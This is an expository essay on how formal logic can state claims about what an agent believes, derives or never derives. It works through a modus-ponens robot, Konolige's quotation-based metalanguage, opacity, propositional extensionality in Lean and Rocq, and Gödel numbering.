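# Stating claims about an agent's reasoning in formal logic: quotation, modal operators and default rules

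## What kinds of claims about an agent's reasoning do we want to state?

A formal logic is an artificial language with exact rules of grammar and an account of which sentences follow from which others. Mathematicians use such languages to reason about numbers and sets, and engineers use them to check circuits and programs. Philosophers and computer scientists also use them to describe reasoners. They want to state, as exactly as in an equation, that a person or machine holds some premise, can work out some conclusion, has not worked it out yet, or never will. First-order logic, the standard system, has no direct way to express such claims. Logicians have proposed extensions of it and indirect ways of using it to express them, but disagree about which extensions are necessary.

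An agent here is anything that starts with some sentences and gets others from them, such as a person, a planning program or a theorem prover. Its deductive process is how it applies its own rules, step by step, to get new conclusions from its premises.

### Terms, formulas and proofs

Shapiro and Kouri Kissel's *Classical First-Order Logic* defines a logic as a formal language plus a system of deduction, an account of meaning, or both. In a first-order language, the basic pieces are terms, which stand for things. A term can be a constant such as d (here, a particular door), a variable such as x, or a compound such as key(d) ("the key of d"). A predicate stands for a property or a relation and combines with a fixed number of terms to make a formula, such as Locked(d) for "d is locked" or Opens(k, d) for "k opens d". We build longer formulas from shorter ones with ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or",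 allowing both), → ("if … then"), ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there is"). For example, ∀x(Locked(x) → ∃y Opens(y, x)) means that for everything locked there is something that opens it.

A formula with no free variables is a sentence. Locked(x) is not a sentence, because x is unspecified. The grammar separates terms from formulas because a term refers to something, while a sentence is true or false. When a sentence's inner structure does not matter, a single letter can stand for it, so p might be "the door is locked".

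An inference rule permits a step from sentences of a certain shape to a further sentence. The best known rule, modus ponens, permits the step from A and A → B to B. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either a premise or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones. A theory is a set of sentences about some subject, and logicians usually specify one by giving a few sentences and a way of getting the rest. Konolige (1980), in *A First-Order Formalization of Knowledge and Action for a Multiagent Planning System*, applied the word "theory" to agents. In his example, an agent in a world of toy blocks believes that block B is on block C, and that a block with another block on top is not clear. These beliefs belong to what Konolige calls the base set. The agent's theory of the world is the base set plus everything the agent derives from it, including the conclusion that C is not clear.

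A proof is defined by rules that apply to the shapes of sentences, without reference to truth. By contrast, a sentence is a logical consequence of some premises when no interpretation of the language makes the premises true and the sentence false, whether or not anyone has a proof. A deductive system is sound if everything it derives from premises is a logical consequence of them, and complete if it can derive every logical consequence of them. Classical first-order logic has both properties, so a mathematician can use "follows from" and "provable from" interchangeably with little harm. Doing so for an agent leads to mistakes, because the agent may have fewer rules than the logician and needs time to apply the ones it has.

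### A robot with one rule

Consider a robot whose only inference rule is modus ponens. At each step it applies the rule once to every pair of sentences that fits, and adds the results to its stock. It starts with six premises:

- p: the door is locked.
- p → q: if the door is locked, the robot needs a key.
- q → r: if it needs a key, it will be late.
- s ∨ t: the key is on the desk or in the drawer.
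- s → u: if the key is on the desk, it is in the office.
- t → u: if the key is in the drawer, it is in the office.

At step 1 the robot combines p with p → q and gets q. It cannot get r in the same step, because it did not have q when the step began. At step 2 it combines q with q → r and gets r. At step 3 it finds nothing new. The two unused conditionals need s or t, and the robot has neither, only the weaker sentence "s or t". No premise has s or t as its "then" part, so modus ponens will never produce either one. Without one of them it will never produce u, so the robot never gets beyond eight sentences.

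Yet u follows from the premises. Of the 64 ways to assign true or false to the letters p to u, only three make all six premises true. In all three, p, q, r and u are true, and the only difference is whether s, t or both are true. A person reaches u by cases, supposing first that the key is on the desk and then that it is in the drawer, and concluding each time that it is in the office. The robot has no rule for making a supposition and later dropping it. Its one rule is sound, but its deductive system is incomplete.

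Modus ponens is often the only rule of a complete system. Such systems, which logicians call Hilbert systems, have logical axioms that make up for the missing rules. Konolige equips his agents in this way, but the robot has no such axioms. Suppose it also had the premise (s → u) → ((t → u) → ((s ∨ t) → u)), which is an instance of a standard axiom for "or". It would use s → u to get (t → u) → ((s ∨ t) → u) at step 1, t → u to get (s ∨ t) → u at step 2, and s ∨ t to get u at step 3. Because the added premise is true under every interpretation, it doesn't change what follows from the premises, but it does change what the robot derives.

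The same gap appears on a larger scale in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which studies how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The paper describes someone who knows exactly which program a computer runs but is unsure of its output. The person may need to look at the input because they have not seen it. Or they may need to think more because they have not worked out what the program computes, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even. The robot's ignorance of u is a matter of reasoning, as in the second case, but more thinking would not help the robot.

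*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) defines a "deductive process" as a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, each set containing the one before, like the growing output of a theorem prover. The robot's stock of sentences fits this definition, with six members at the start, seven after step 1 and eight from step 2 on. The definition doesn't specify how a sentence gets into a set. For the robot, and for agents generally in what follows, the agent's own rules put it there.

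### Six test claims

An observer who understands the robot can make at least these claims about it:

1. The robot holds p as a premise.
2. The robot can derive r.
3. The robot has r by step 2 but not by step 1.
4. The robot never derives u.
5. Everything the robot derives is true.
6. The robot assumes v, that the corridor is clear, unless it can derive ¬v.

The robot cannot express any of these six claims. It reasons in the object language, which has letters for doors, keys and corridors. The claims belong to the metalanguage, in which an observer describes the robot's reasoning, and which also needs words for premises, steps and derivations. Konolige's metalanguage has separate predicates for being a basic fact of an agent's theory, being provable in that theory, and being true. An observer can therefore say separately that the robot was given r, that the robot can derive r, and that r is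 true. Only the claim that the robot can derive r is certain.

Claim 3 needs a count of steps, and the count depends on how the agent works. In *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, Jago models agents that, like the robot, reason only by a form of modus ponens, but that apply one rule at a time, in no fixed order. In his example, a shop's program has a rule that anyone who spends over 1,000 is a premium customer, and another that premium customers get 10% off any product. It starts with the facts that Jones has spent that much and that an iBook and a pair of sunglasses are for sale. In the first cycle it concludes that Jones is a premium customer. In the second it derives the discount on one of the two products, and in the third the discount on the other. So the program can derive the iBook discount in two cycles, but is only guaranteed to have it after three. A language for describing agents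 in general therefore has to distinguish "can have by step 2" from "must have by step 2", even though the two coincide for the robot, which draws every available conclusion at once.

Claim 4, that the robot never derives u, does not imply that it derives ¬u, and in fact it derives neither. Similarly, the robot has the sentence s ∨ t but has neither s nor t. Konolige makes both points with his blocks example: every agent that reasons logically believes that C is either clear or not clear, but it is a much stronger claim that the agent believes C is clear or believes C is not clear. Claim 4 also covers all steps, however late. This robot produces nothing new after step 2, so watching it for one more step settles the matter. If an agent never ran out of new conclusions, watching it could not settle the matter, and an observer would need an argument, like the one above about s and t, to show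 that a given sentence never turns up.

Claim 5 depends on the world as well as on the robot. Modus ponens never leads from truths to a falsehood, so if the six premises are true, everything the robot derives is true. But if someone unlocked the door a minute ago, then p is false, and q and r may well be false too, even though the robot has reasoned without error. Konolige states the claim generally, as the condition that for every sentence f, if the agent's theory proves f, then f is true. He notes that it will not hold of every agent.

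In claim 6 the robot concludes something because it has failed to derive something else. Its premises do not mention the corridor, so it cannot derive ¬v, and it assumes v. If it is then told that the corridor is blocked, it has to give up v. By contrast, no new premise can make it lose q or r, since modus ponens only adds sentences. The exact wording of the claim also matters, because the condition is about what the robot can derive, which may be less than what follows from its premises. If we add the premises s → ¬v and t → ¬v, then ¬v follows by cases, as u did. But the robot cannot reason by cases, so it goes on assuming that the corridor is clear, even though ¬v follows from its premises.

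### Who needs such claims

An observer with a complete list of an agent's premises and a copy of its rules could run the agent instead of describing its reasoning in a metalanguage. Konolige's system can do this by passing the list to a theorem prover and seeing what it derives. Often the observer has no such list. The observer may know that an agent believes one of two things without knowing which, and no list of the agent's beliefs can record that.

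Planning programs face this problem whenever they share a world with other agents. Konolige wanted a program that could cooperate with others like itself, which requires predicting what the others know and intend. Such a program must also predict what it will know after acting, since some actions, such as tests, are useful only for the information they provide. A second robot deciding whether to help the first with the locked door has to work out whether the first will realise that it is going to be late (claim 2) and how soon (claim 3). If the second robot concludes that the first will never work out that the key is in the office (claim 4), it can tell the first where the key is.

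Other claims of this kind come from theories of agents that reason about themselves or about agents they build. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the problem of an initial agent that decides what its much more intelligent successor will be like. The problem also arises for a single agent that learns over time, because its present self has to treat its future self as part of the environment. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask under what conditions an agent would leave its later self, or another agent, unmodified even if it could make changes. They adopt from earlier work the requirement that the trusting agent may be unable to predict what the other will do. The trusting agent then cannot establish claims like 2 and 3, which trace particular conclusions, so its trust has to rest on general claims like claim 5.

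Early research on this question studied agents that had to prove their actions good before taking them, and it ran into Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about the truth of its own theorems. Ahrenbach (2024) argues in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* that the most widely used logics of knowledge and belief have the same problem once their agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. Claim 5 is harmless when an observer makes it about the robot, but it needs much more care when an agent makes it about itself.

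The grammar of first-order logic is the first obstacle to stating such a claim, whether an observer or the agent itself is stating it. The slides for the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* give the example "Janine believes Cronos is father of Zeus". Writing this as Bel(Janine, Father(Zeus, Cronos)) breaks the grammar, because Father(Zeus, Cronos) is a formula in a place where only a term is allowed.

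## Why can't first-order logic or a proof assistant state them directly?

Moore (1977), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, argued that a planning program cannot treat "know" as just another relation, like "opens" or "is on top of". If a program already reasons in first-order logic about keys and doors, adding a Knows predicate is not enough for it to reason about what other agents know, because the predicate conflicts with the logic's grammar and its treatment of equality. Claims about derivation raise a further problem because inference rules are not sentences. Some theorem provers have a more permissive grammar, but that alone does not give the predicate the right meaning.

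### Formulas in the place of terms

Believes(robot, p → q) is ungrammatical in the same way as the sentence about Janine, so it is neither true nor false. Claim 5, that everything the robot derives is true, has the same problem. The obvious way to write it, ∀x(Derives(robot, x) → x), uses x as a term inside the inner brackets and as a formula after the arrow, but a first-order variable can only be a term.

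The observer can get around the grammar by inventing a separate predicate for each sentence, such as HasP for "has the sentence p" and HasPQ for "has the sentence p → q". Claim 1 then becomes something like HasP(robot), which is grammatical. But the new predicates have no inner parts, so nothing in the logic connects HasPQ with HasP and HasQ. To describe a single use of modus ponens, the observer has to add the axiom (HasP(robot) ∧ HasPQ(robot)) → HasQ(robot). The robot has four conditionals, so the observer needs four such axioms. For an agent that can form infinitely many sentences, the observer needs infinitely many. No single axiom can replace them, because "for all sentences A and B" would again need variables that stand for formulas.

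### Substituting equals for equals

Suppose we relax the grammar and allow a formula after Knows. First-order logic with equality has a rule that if a = b, then whatever holds of a holds of b. Let the robot's door d also be the building's fire exit, e, and suppose that no sentence in the robot's stock mentions a fire exit. Then:

1. Knows(robot, Locked(d)) is true.
2. d = e is true.
3. Knows(robot, Locked(e)) is false.

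First-order logic lets us replace a name with another name for the same thing, but doing this in a claim about belief can turn a truth into a falsehood. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, Philip believes that Cicero denounced Catiline but not that Tully did, although Cicero and Tully are the same man. A place in a sentence where swapping such names can change the truth value is called an opaque context. Ordinary first-order predicates create no such contexts. Whether Opens(k, d) is true depends on which door d is, not on what we call it.

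Gat (1987), in *Reasoning About Knowledge Using Extensional Logics*, discusses a version of this problem with phone numbers. If John knows Mary's number, and Mary and Bill share a number, the substitution rule implies that John knows Bill's number, though he may not. Gat considers giving up the rule but finds this too drastic, because a program should be able to infer that if John dialled Mary's number, he also dialled Bill's, whether he knew it or not.

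Forbidding substitution only after words like "knows" is not enough, because another standard rule also fails there. That rule lets us go from a statement about a particular thing to "there is something for which this is true". Suppose John knows that Mary and Bill have the same phone number but doesn't know what it is. From Knows(John, phone(Mary) = phone(Bill)), the rule gives ∃x Knows(John, phone(Mary) = x), which says there is a number that John knows to be Mary's. That is false, because John doesn't know Mary's number.

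### Inference rules are not sentences

Claims 2, 3, 4 and 6 are about what the robot derives, so they depend on its one rule, modus ponens. We can apply a logic's rules, but we can't state them in its formulas. The same is true of proof assistants, programs for writing proofs that a machine can check. Two of the best known, Lean and Rocq, use forms of type theory, a family of languages in which a proposition is a type and a proof is an element of that type. In the textbook *Introduction to Homotopy Type Theory* (2022), an inference rule is a finite list of judgments above a line and a single judgment below it. Judgments include "A is a type", "a is an element of A" and "a is a proof of p". *Canonicity and Computability in Homotopy Type Theory* (2023) describes judgments as external statements, made in a metatheory, that cannot interact with the theory itself. So a user can establish that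 something is a proof of p, but cannot put "not" in front of that judgment to get a new proposition.

The conditional A → B is the closest the language comes to expressing the judgment that B is deducible from A. *Prove-It* (2020), which describes a proof assistant of the same name, compares the two. Unlike implications, judgments can't be nested inside one another. The truth of A → B depends only on whether A and B are true, while the judgment also depends on how complete the theory is.

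Let Γ be the robot's six premises joined by "and". The formula Γ → r doesn't express claim 2, that the robot can derive r. It is true under every interpretation, but so is Γ → u, and the robot never derives u. Nor does ¬(Γ → u) express claim 4, because it means that the premises are true and u is false, which is impossible. Claim 6, that the robot assumes v unless it can derive ¬v, can't be translated as ¬(Γ → ¬v) → v. The part before the last arrow means that Γ and v are both true, so the whole formula is true under every interpretation, whatever the robot assumes.

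### Provers that accept formulas as arguments

Grammar is the easiest of these obstacles to remove. *A First Class Boolean Sort in First-Order Theorem Proving and TPTP* (Kotelnikov, Kovács and Voronkov, 2015) presents FOOL, an extension of first-order logic in which formulas are terms of a type called bool. FOOL is designed for checking programs, where a condition can be a test in one line and a stored value in another. SMT-LIB (2026), a standard input language for solvers that check formulas against background theories such as arithmetic, also treats formulas as terms. Both languages accept Believes(robot, p → q). FOOL also accepts the attempted formula for claim 5, because its variables can range over bool.

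The formulas are now grammatical, but they have the wrong meaning. FOOL requires bool to have exactly two members, 0 for false and 1 for true, and SMT-LIB also interprets its Boolean type as a two-element set. The only information that reaches Believes about p → q is therefore whether it is true. A function from two truth values to two truth values has only four possible forms:

| Value for a true sentence | Value for a false sentence | What the agent believes |
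|---|---|---|
| true | true | everything |
| false | false | nothing |
| true | false | every truth and no falsehood |
| false | true | every falsehood and no truth |

None of these describes the robot. If its premises are true, p and u are both true, yet the robot has p and never gets u. Adding a step number to the predicate doesn't help, because after step 1 the robot has q but not r, and both are true. Claim 5 even has an absurd consequence here. An agent would have no false beliefs only if it believed nothing or believed exactly the truths, so an agent with one true premise that never derives a falsehood would have to believe every truth.

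Classical higher-order logic, in which variables can also range over predicates and functions, gives the same four forms in its standard models. *Higher-Order Semantics and Extensionality* (Benzmüller, Brown and Kohlhase, 2004) connects the problem with Boolean extensionality, an axiom that makes equivalent propositions equal and so lets us substitute either for the other. Under this axiom, if John believes that Phil is a woodchuck, he also believes that Phil is a groundhog, even if he doesn't know that the two words name the same animal. Likewise, if it is obvious that 2 + 2 = 4, Fermat's last theorem is obvious too, since both are true.

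Benzmüller and colleagues also define models in which the axiom fails. These models can have more than two truth values, which a valuation sorts into good and bad. A sentence is valid in a model if its value is good, so two valid sentences can have different values. In one of these models, Phil is both a woodchuck and a groundhog, and John believes that Phil is a woodchuck but not that Phil is a groundhog.

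Without the restriction to two truth values, we lose some theorems, including some that an observer of the robot would not want. With two truth values, it is a theorem that any property P that holds of X and of Y also holds of X ∧ Y. If we read P as "the robot has", this is false, because the robot gets both p and q, but none of its eight sentences is a conjunction. Benzmüller and colleagues also report that TPS, an automatic higher-order prover, cannot refute c(A) together with ¬c(¬¬A). They count this as incompleteness relative to models with two truth values. But if c means "the agent believes", the two formulas describe an agent that believes A and has not inferred ¬¬A, which is possible.

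### The same collapse in Lean, and what changes in Rocq

Lean has a type, Prop, whose members are propositions rather than truth values, so it might seem better able to state claims about belief directly. Let B be any function from Prop to Prop, read as "the robot believes". Suppose a and b are both true and B(a) holds.

1. Since b is true, a → b. Since a is true, b → a. So a ↔ b.
2. The axiom of propositional extensionality, which Lean calls propext, turns a ↔ b into a = b.
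3. Replacing a with b in B(a) gives B(b).

So if the robot believes one truth, it believes them all. The argument also works for two false propositions, since they imply each other. The textbook *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* confirms steps 2 and 3. Its example theorem thm₂ uses propext to derive p(b) from a ↔ b and p(a), for any function p from Prop to Prop. The textbook also explains that Lean's standard axioms imply the law of excluded middle, that every proposition is true or false. Propext and excluded middle together leave only two distinct propositions, as Coq's *Library Stdlib.Logic.ClassicalFacts* notes, so there are again only four belief functions. Lean tracks which axioms each proof depends on, so a user can check that a particular proof doesn't use propext. But the assumptions p, u, B(p) and ¬B(u) remain contradictory in Lean, because another proof can use propext to derive a contradiction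 from them.

Rocq (formerly Coq) also has a type Prop but does not build in propositional extensionality. Rocq's *PropExtensionality.v* states it as an axiom that users can load. Without it, step 2 fails. *The next 700 syntactical models of type theory* describes models showing that the axiom is not derivable in a core calculus of the kind Rocq uses. In a model where the axiom fails, some equivalent propositions a and b are not equal. If B(x) means "x = a", then B holds of a but not of b. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), Gabriel Ebner and Floris van Doorn use this kind of function to show that a rule for substituting equivalent propositions in every context implies propext.

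An observer working in Rocq can therefore declare an unspecified B and assume that it holds of one proposition and fails of an equivalent one, but cannot define such a B and prove that it separates them. *Consistency of the Predicative Calculus of Cumulative Inductive Constructions (pCuIC)* (2017) constructs a model of a calculus close to Rocq's in which propositional extensionality holds. That model could not exist if a function definable in the calculus provably separated two provably equivalent propositions. So the observer has to assume the facts about B, because no definition of B on Prop would let them be derived from the robot's premises and its rule.

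Opacity also remains a problem. Barras, Coquand and Huber note in *A Generalization of Takeuti-Gandy Interpretation* that an operator on propositions may fail to preserve logical equivalence. But in their type theory, as in Rocq's, any property of a thing also holds of whatever is equal to it. From d = e and B(Locked(d)) we still get B(Locked(e)), so the robot believes that the fire exit is locked. Type theory also treats expressions that compute to the same result as interchangeable. Suppose a user defines a function that calculates the digits of π, and let n be the 87,653rd digit. In Rocq, an agent that believes n = n then also believes that the 87,653rd digit is n, without having calculated it.

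Future versions of SMT-LIB will not make these claims much easier to state directly. The SMT-LIB 3 proposal makes the language higher-order and borrows much from the calculus behind Rocq and Lean, but it keeps formulas as terms of a two-element Boolean type.

### A separate database for each agent

A programmer could keep a separate database of facts for each agent instead of describing beliefs in the logic. The program records that John knows P by adding P to John's database, and it predicts what John will conclude by running a theorem prover on that database. Every entry is an ordinary first-order sentence, so it is grammatical. Substitution also causes no trouble, as long as the database omits equations that John does not know.

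Moore objects that many reports about what John knows do not correspond to any entry in a database of his knowledge. For example, we may know that "John knows P or John knows Q" is true without knowing which he knows. If we add P ∨ Q to his database, we record only the weaker claim that he knows the disjunction. If we add P alone or Q alone, we claim more than we know.

The program could instead keep alternative databases for John, one with P and one with Q, and accept only what holds in both. But each independent disjunctive report doubles the number of combinations to consider, so two reports leave four and ten leave 1,024. Moore counts six databases for two reports, a figure that can be reached by adding the two databases created after the first report to the four created after the second.

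The report "John doesn't know P" also fails. If we add ¬P to the database, we record that John knows P to be false. If we leave P out, the database is the same as if we had no idea whether John knows P. Leaving P out works only when we have a complete list of what John knows, as we do for the robot. With a complete list we can see that claim 4 is true, but we still have no sentence stating it that we could deny, use as a premise or attribute to another agent.

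### What "directly" means

A direct claim about a sentence contains the sentence itself. If p → q means that the robot needs a key if the door is locked, then the claim that the robot believes this would be written Believes(robot, p → q). First-order logic does not allow a formula as an argument to a predicate. FOOL, SMT-LIB and Lean do, but whether the robot believes a formula can then depend only on whether the formula is true. Rocq does not have this restriction unless propositional extensionality is added as an axiom, but it still allows equal terms to replace each other inside the formula.

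An observer can still put something else in that place. For example, if we number the robot's premises and p → q is number 2, we can use the ordinary first-order formula Premise(robot, 2) to mean that the robot has p → q as a premise. Other indirect methods include naming every sentence, defining the agent's language as data inside a proof assistant, and describing the situations an agent cannot rule out, which is Moore's own solution.

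Gat goes further and argues that standard first-order logic is enough for most knowledge claims if we choose the predicates with care. He blames the phone number puzzle on the use of functions. Phone(Mary) is a term, so the equality rule applies to it. Gat replaces it with a relation and writes "John knows Mary's phone number" as ∃x Knows(John, Phone-of(Mary, x)). To say that Mary and Bill have the same number, he writes ∀x(Phone-of(Mary, x) ↔ Phone-of(Bill, x)). This is not an equation, so we can't use it to substitute one term for another, and we can't conclude that John knows Bill's number unless he also knows that the numbers are the same. We can still conclude that John dialled Bill's number, because he dialled some x that is Mary's number, and that x is also Bill's.

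The fire exit example has no function to replace. For such cases, Gat treats everyday names as labels that an agent may or may not know. We would use one constant, d, for the door and write Knows(robot, Locked(d)) and ¬Knows(robot, Label-of(d, "fire exit")). We would no longer need the equation d = e, and what the robot doesn't know would be a fact about labels.

Gat tested the approach with a program called Superchain, which added about thirty lines of code to a simple theorem prover of about a hundred. In one test, he gave it the premises that Jim knows that John knows Mary's number, and that Sam knows that John knows that Mary's number is the same as Bill's. Superchain deduced that John knows Bill's number. But "John knows Mary's number" resembles a disjunction with a case for every possible number, so Gat had to add a second version of Knows to stop Superchain from concluding that Jim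 knows the number too. He calls this solution "rather ad hoc".

He also says that the vast majority of real-world problems require reasoning about time, and that it is not yet known exactly which problems his method can solve. Superchain works out an agent's conclusions by running its own prover on the facts the agent knows, so it treats every agent as able to deduce whatever its prover can. For claim 4, an observer would need to describe an agent whose rules are weaker than the program's.

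Gat's choice of predicates deals with opacity, but Knows(John, Phone-of(Mary, x)) still has a formula as an argument, which first-order logic doesn't allow. Gat therefore treats Knows as a predicate of Gödel numbers, which are codes for propositions. In Superchain, the codes are lists of symbols. His first-order logic thus states what John knows indirectly, in the sense above, by naming the proposition.

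## Can naming sentences inside first-order logic solve the problem?

Gat's codes work because a first-order term can stand for anything, including a sentence. An ordinary predicate can therefore apply to the name of a formula, though not to the formula itself. Naming sentences in this way is called quotation, and writing "the agent believes" as a predicate of quoted sentences is called the predicate treatment of belief. Its supporters hold that describing reasoners, like describing numbers or sets, requires only new terms and axioms, not a new logic. Claims 1 to 5 about the robot can all be written as first-order formulas of this kind, and the main drawback is that the proofs are longer.

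### Konolige's metalanguage

Konolige's metalanguage is an ordinary first-order language with terms of different sorts, some for things in the world, such as agents and blocks, and others for formulas of the object language. If P is a letter of the object language, P′ is a term for that letter. The functions not, and, or and imp build terms for longer formulas, so imp(P′, Q′) stands for the formula P → Q. Like the phrase "Fermat's last theorem", this term refers to something that is true or false, but the term itself is neither. Konolige abbreviates such terms with quotation marks, writing 'P → Q' for imp(P′, Q′).

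The function th takes an agent to its theory, and three predicates apply to formulas. FACT(t, f) means that f is in the base set of theory t, PR(t, f) that f is provable in t, and TRUE(f) that f is true in the world. Two axioms connect the first two:

- ∀t∀f (FACT(t, f) → PR(t, f))
- ∀t∀f∀g ((PR(t, imp(f, g)) ∧ PR(t, f)) → PR(t, g))

The first makes every premise provable. The second describes modus ponens for every conditional at once, because f and g are variables that range over formulas.

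The logical axioms that Konolige adds for his agents let them derive every logical consequence of their premises. He admits that people can't do this, and that he made this assumption to keep the paper manageable. He considers it an advantage of his approach that the metalanguage could describe other inference procedures. To describe the robot, we leave out the logical axioms.

Belief and knowledge then have short definitions:

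- BEL(a, f) ↔ PR(th(a), f)
- KNOW(a, f) ↔ (BEL(a, f) ∧ TRUE(f))

The second definition is too broad, because a true belief can be a lucky guess. In *The Syntactic Theory of Belief and Knowledge*, Haas (1983) gives the example of someone who correctly predicts that a 30-to-1 horse will win. Haas sets the problem aside, and none of the six test claims depends on it.

Konolige's axioms for TRUE and PR show how truth differs from provability:

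| Formula | Truth | Provability |
|---|---|---|
| not(f) | TRUE(not(f)) ↔ ¬TRUE(f) | PR(t, not(f)) → ¬PR(t, f) |
| or(f, g) | TRUE(or(f, g)) ↔ (TRUE(f) ∨ TRUE(g)) | (PR(t, f) ∨ PR(t, g)) → PR(t, or(f, g)) |
| and(f, g) | TRUE(and(f, g)) ↔ (TRUE(f) ∧ TRUE(g)) | PR(t, and(f, g)) ↔ (PR(t, f) ∧ PR(t, g)) |
| imp(f, g) | TRUE(imp(f, g)) ↔ (TRUE(f) → TRUE(g)) | PR(t, imp(f, g)) → (PR(t, f) → PR(t, g)) |

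Every line holds in both directions for truth, but only the line for "and" does for provability. The line for "not" also requires the theory to be consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves both f and ¬f.

Because the line for "or" runs only one way, two claims about agent A and block C come apart:

- PR(th(A), 'Clear(C)') ∨ PR(th(A), '¬Clear(C)')
- PR(th(A), 'Clear(C) ∨ ¬Clear(C)')

The first claim, that A has an opinion about C, is stronger. The second is true of all Konolige's agents but not of the robot, which never derives tautologies like this one. The provability lines for "or" and "and" also don't hold for the robot, which has p and q separately but not p ∧ q.

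The reports that Moore could not enter in a database are just as easy to write. "John knows P or John knows Q" is KNOW(John, 'P') ∨ KNOW(John, 'Q'), and "John doesn't know P" is ¬KNOW(John, 'P').

Quotation also solves the fire exit problem. The terms 'Locked(d)' and 'Locked(e)' stand for two different formulas, one containing the letter d and the other the letter e. The equation d = e is about the door, not the letters, so even an unrestricted substitution rule cannot turn one term into the other.

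### The robot's reasoning in first-order formulas

Let R be short for th(robot). Claim 1, that the robot holds p as a premise, is FACT(R, 'p'). Claim 2, that it can derive r, is PR(R, 'r'), and the observer can prove it:

1. The robot's premises include p, p → q and q → r, so the first axiom gives PR(R, 'p'), PR(R, 'p → q') and PR(R, 'q → r').
2. From PR(R, 'p → q') and PR(R, 'p'), the second axiom gives PR(R, 'q').
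3. From PR(R, 'q → r') and PR(R, 'q'), the second axiom gives PR(R, 'r').

Claim 3, that the robot has r by step 2 but not by step 1, needs a step number, which PR doesn't have. We can add a predicate HAS(t, f, n), meaning that f is in the stock after step n, with two axioms that hold for all t, f, g and n:

- HAS(t, f, 0) ↔ FACT(t, f)
- HAS(t, g, n + 1) ↔ (HAS(t, g, n) ∨ ∃f (HAS(t, f, n) ∧ HAS(t, imp(f, g), n)))

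Claim 3 is then HAS(R, 'r', 2) ∧ ¬HAS(R, 'r', 1). The proof of the first half is like the proof of claim 2. For the second half, the observer has to rule out every way r could have arrived by step 1. This requires an axiom that lists the six premises as the only ones, and axioms that make different names stand for different formulas, so that, for example, 'p' ≠ 'q'. It follows that r cannot arrive in one step, because the only premise of the form f → r is q → r, and q is not a premise.

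Haas's predicate "believe" also includes time, but as an interval on a clock instead of a count of steps. It applies to an agent, a sentence and an interval. It covers only sentences that the agent can look up in constant time, not those it could infer "after ten minutes of puzzling". Haas's "believe" is therefore closer to claim 3, while Konolige's BEL is closer to claim 2.

Claim 4, that the robot never derives u, is ¬PR(R, 'u'). This doesn't follow from anything so far about PR, even with the complete list of premises. The two axioms for PR only add to what is provable. If PR held of every formula whatsoever, both would still be true. The observer needs a closure principle, which excludes everything that the premises and the rule do not produce. In first-order logic this takes the form of an induction schema, with one axiom for each formula φ(f) of the metalanguage:

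[∀f (FACT(R, f) → φ(f)) ∧ ∀f∀g ((φ(f) ∧ φ(imp(f, g))) → φ(g))] → ∀f (PR(R, f) → φ(f))

In words, if every premise has some property, and applying modus ponens to formulas with the property always gives a formula with it, then everything provable has the property. To prove claim 4, let φ(f) mean that f is one of the eight sentences in the robot's final stock. All six premises are among the eight. Only two of the conditionals, p → q and q → r, have their "if" part among the eight, and their "then" parts, q and r, are there too. So the robot can derive only sentences among the eight, and it cannot derive u because u is not one of them.

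Defining PR(t, f) as ∃n HAS(t, f, n) doesn't avoid the need for induction. From the axioms for HAS, the observer can prove that the robot lacks u after step 0, after step 1, and after any other particular step. But proving that the robot lacks u after every step takes induction on n.

The same schema, with TRUE for φ, proves claim 5, that everything the robot derives is true: ∀f (PR(R, f) → TRUE(f)). The truth axiom for imp implies that modus ponens preserves truth, so the observer only has to establish that the six premises are true. To do that, the observer needs axioms such as TRUE('p') ↔ Locked(d) and has to check whether the door is locked. Unlike the direct attempt at claim 5, this version is grammatical, because applying TRUE to the name of a formula produces a formula.

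### Sentences as numbers

Names built with the function symbols `imp` and `not` need their own axioms. Gödel numbering, which Kurt Gödel introduced in 1931, needs only arithmetic. Suppose we give p the number 1, q the number 2 and the arrow the number 3. We code a string of symbols by using their numbers as the exponents of successive primes, so p → q becomes 2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 1,350. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so we can always recover the string from its code. The code for p alone is 2 and the code for q alone is 4, so modus ponens leads from the codes 1,350 and 2 to the code 4.

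A proof is a list of sentences, so we can code it as we code a list of numbers. The proof of q from p and p → q gets the code 2² × 3¹³⁵⁰ × 5⁴. "The number m codes a proof of the sentence with code k" is then a claim about the factors of m, which we can in principle check by calculation. PR becomes "there is a number m that codes a proof of the sentence with code k".

The method works for any procedure that a computer can carry out, not just for modus ponens. A run of a program is a finite list of memory states, each fixed by the one before, and such a list also has a code number. So "this program gives y for input n" means that some number codes a list of states that starts with n, obeys the program at each step, and ends with y. Garrabrant and colleagues give the exact condition for a first-order theory Γ to represent computable functions. For every function f that a program can compute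 for all positive whole numbers, there must be a formula γ with two free variables such that, for all n and y:

y = f(n) if and only if Γ proves ∀v (γ(n, v) ↔ v = y)

Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order theory of the whole numbers, meets this condition. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that writing a sentence about f(3) doesn't require calculating f(3). An observer can therefore make a claim about what an agent will have after a million steps without running the agent that long.

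Their "deductive process", the growing sequence of sets D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, shows how much this covers. They picture it as a community of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a shared database. In their standard example, Dₙ is the set of theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most n characters. Each Dₙ is finite, so it has a code number, and a program can calculate that number from n. Peano arithmetic can therefore represent the whole process. For any sentence and any n, it can prove that the sentence is in Dₙ or that it isn't, whichever is true.

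This settles claims like 1 and 3 for any agent that a program can imitate exactly. It also settles claims like 2 when they are true, since a proof can give the step at which the sentence appears. Claims like 4 are harder. Arithmetic can prove for each n separately that a sentence is not in Dₙ, but proving it for all n requires induction, and for some agents even induction is not enough. For example, suppose an agent lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and Peano arithmetic could prove every true claim that this agent never produces a given sentence. A program could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for both a proof of the sentence and a proof that it never appears, which logicians have known since the 1930s to be impossible.

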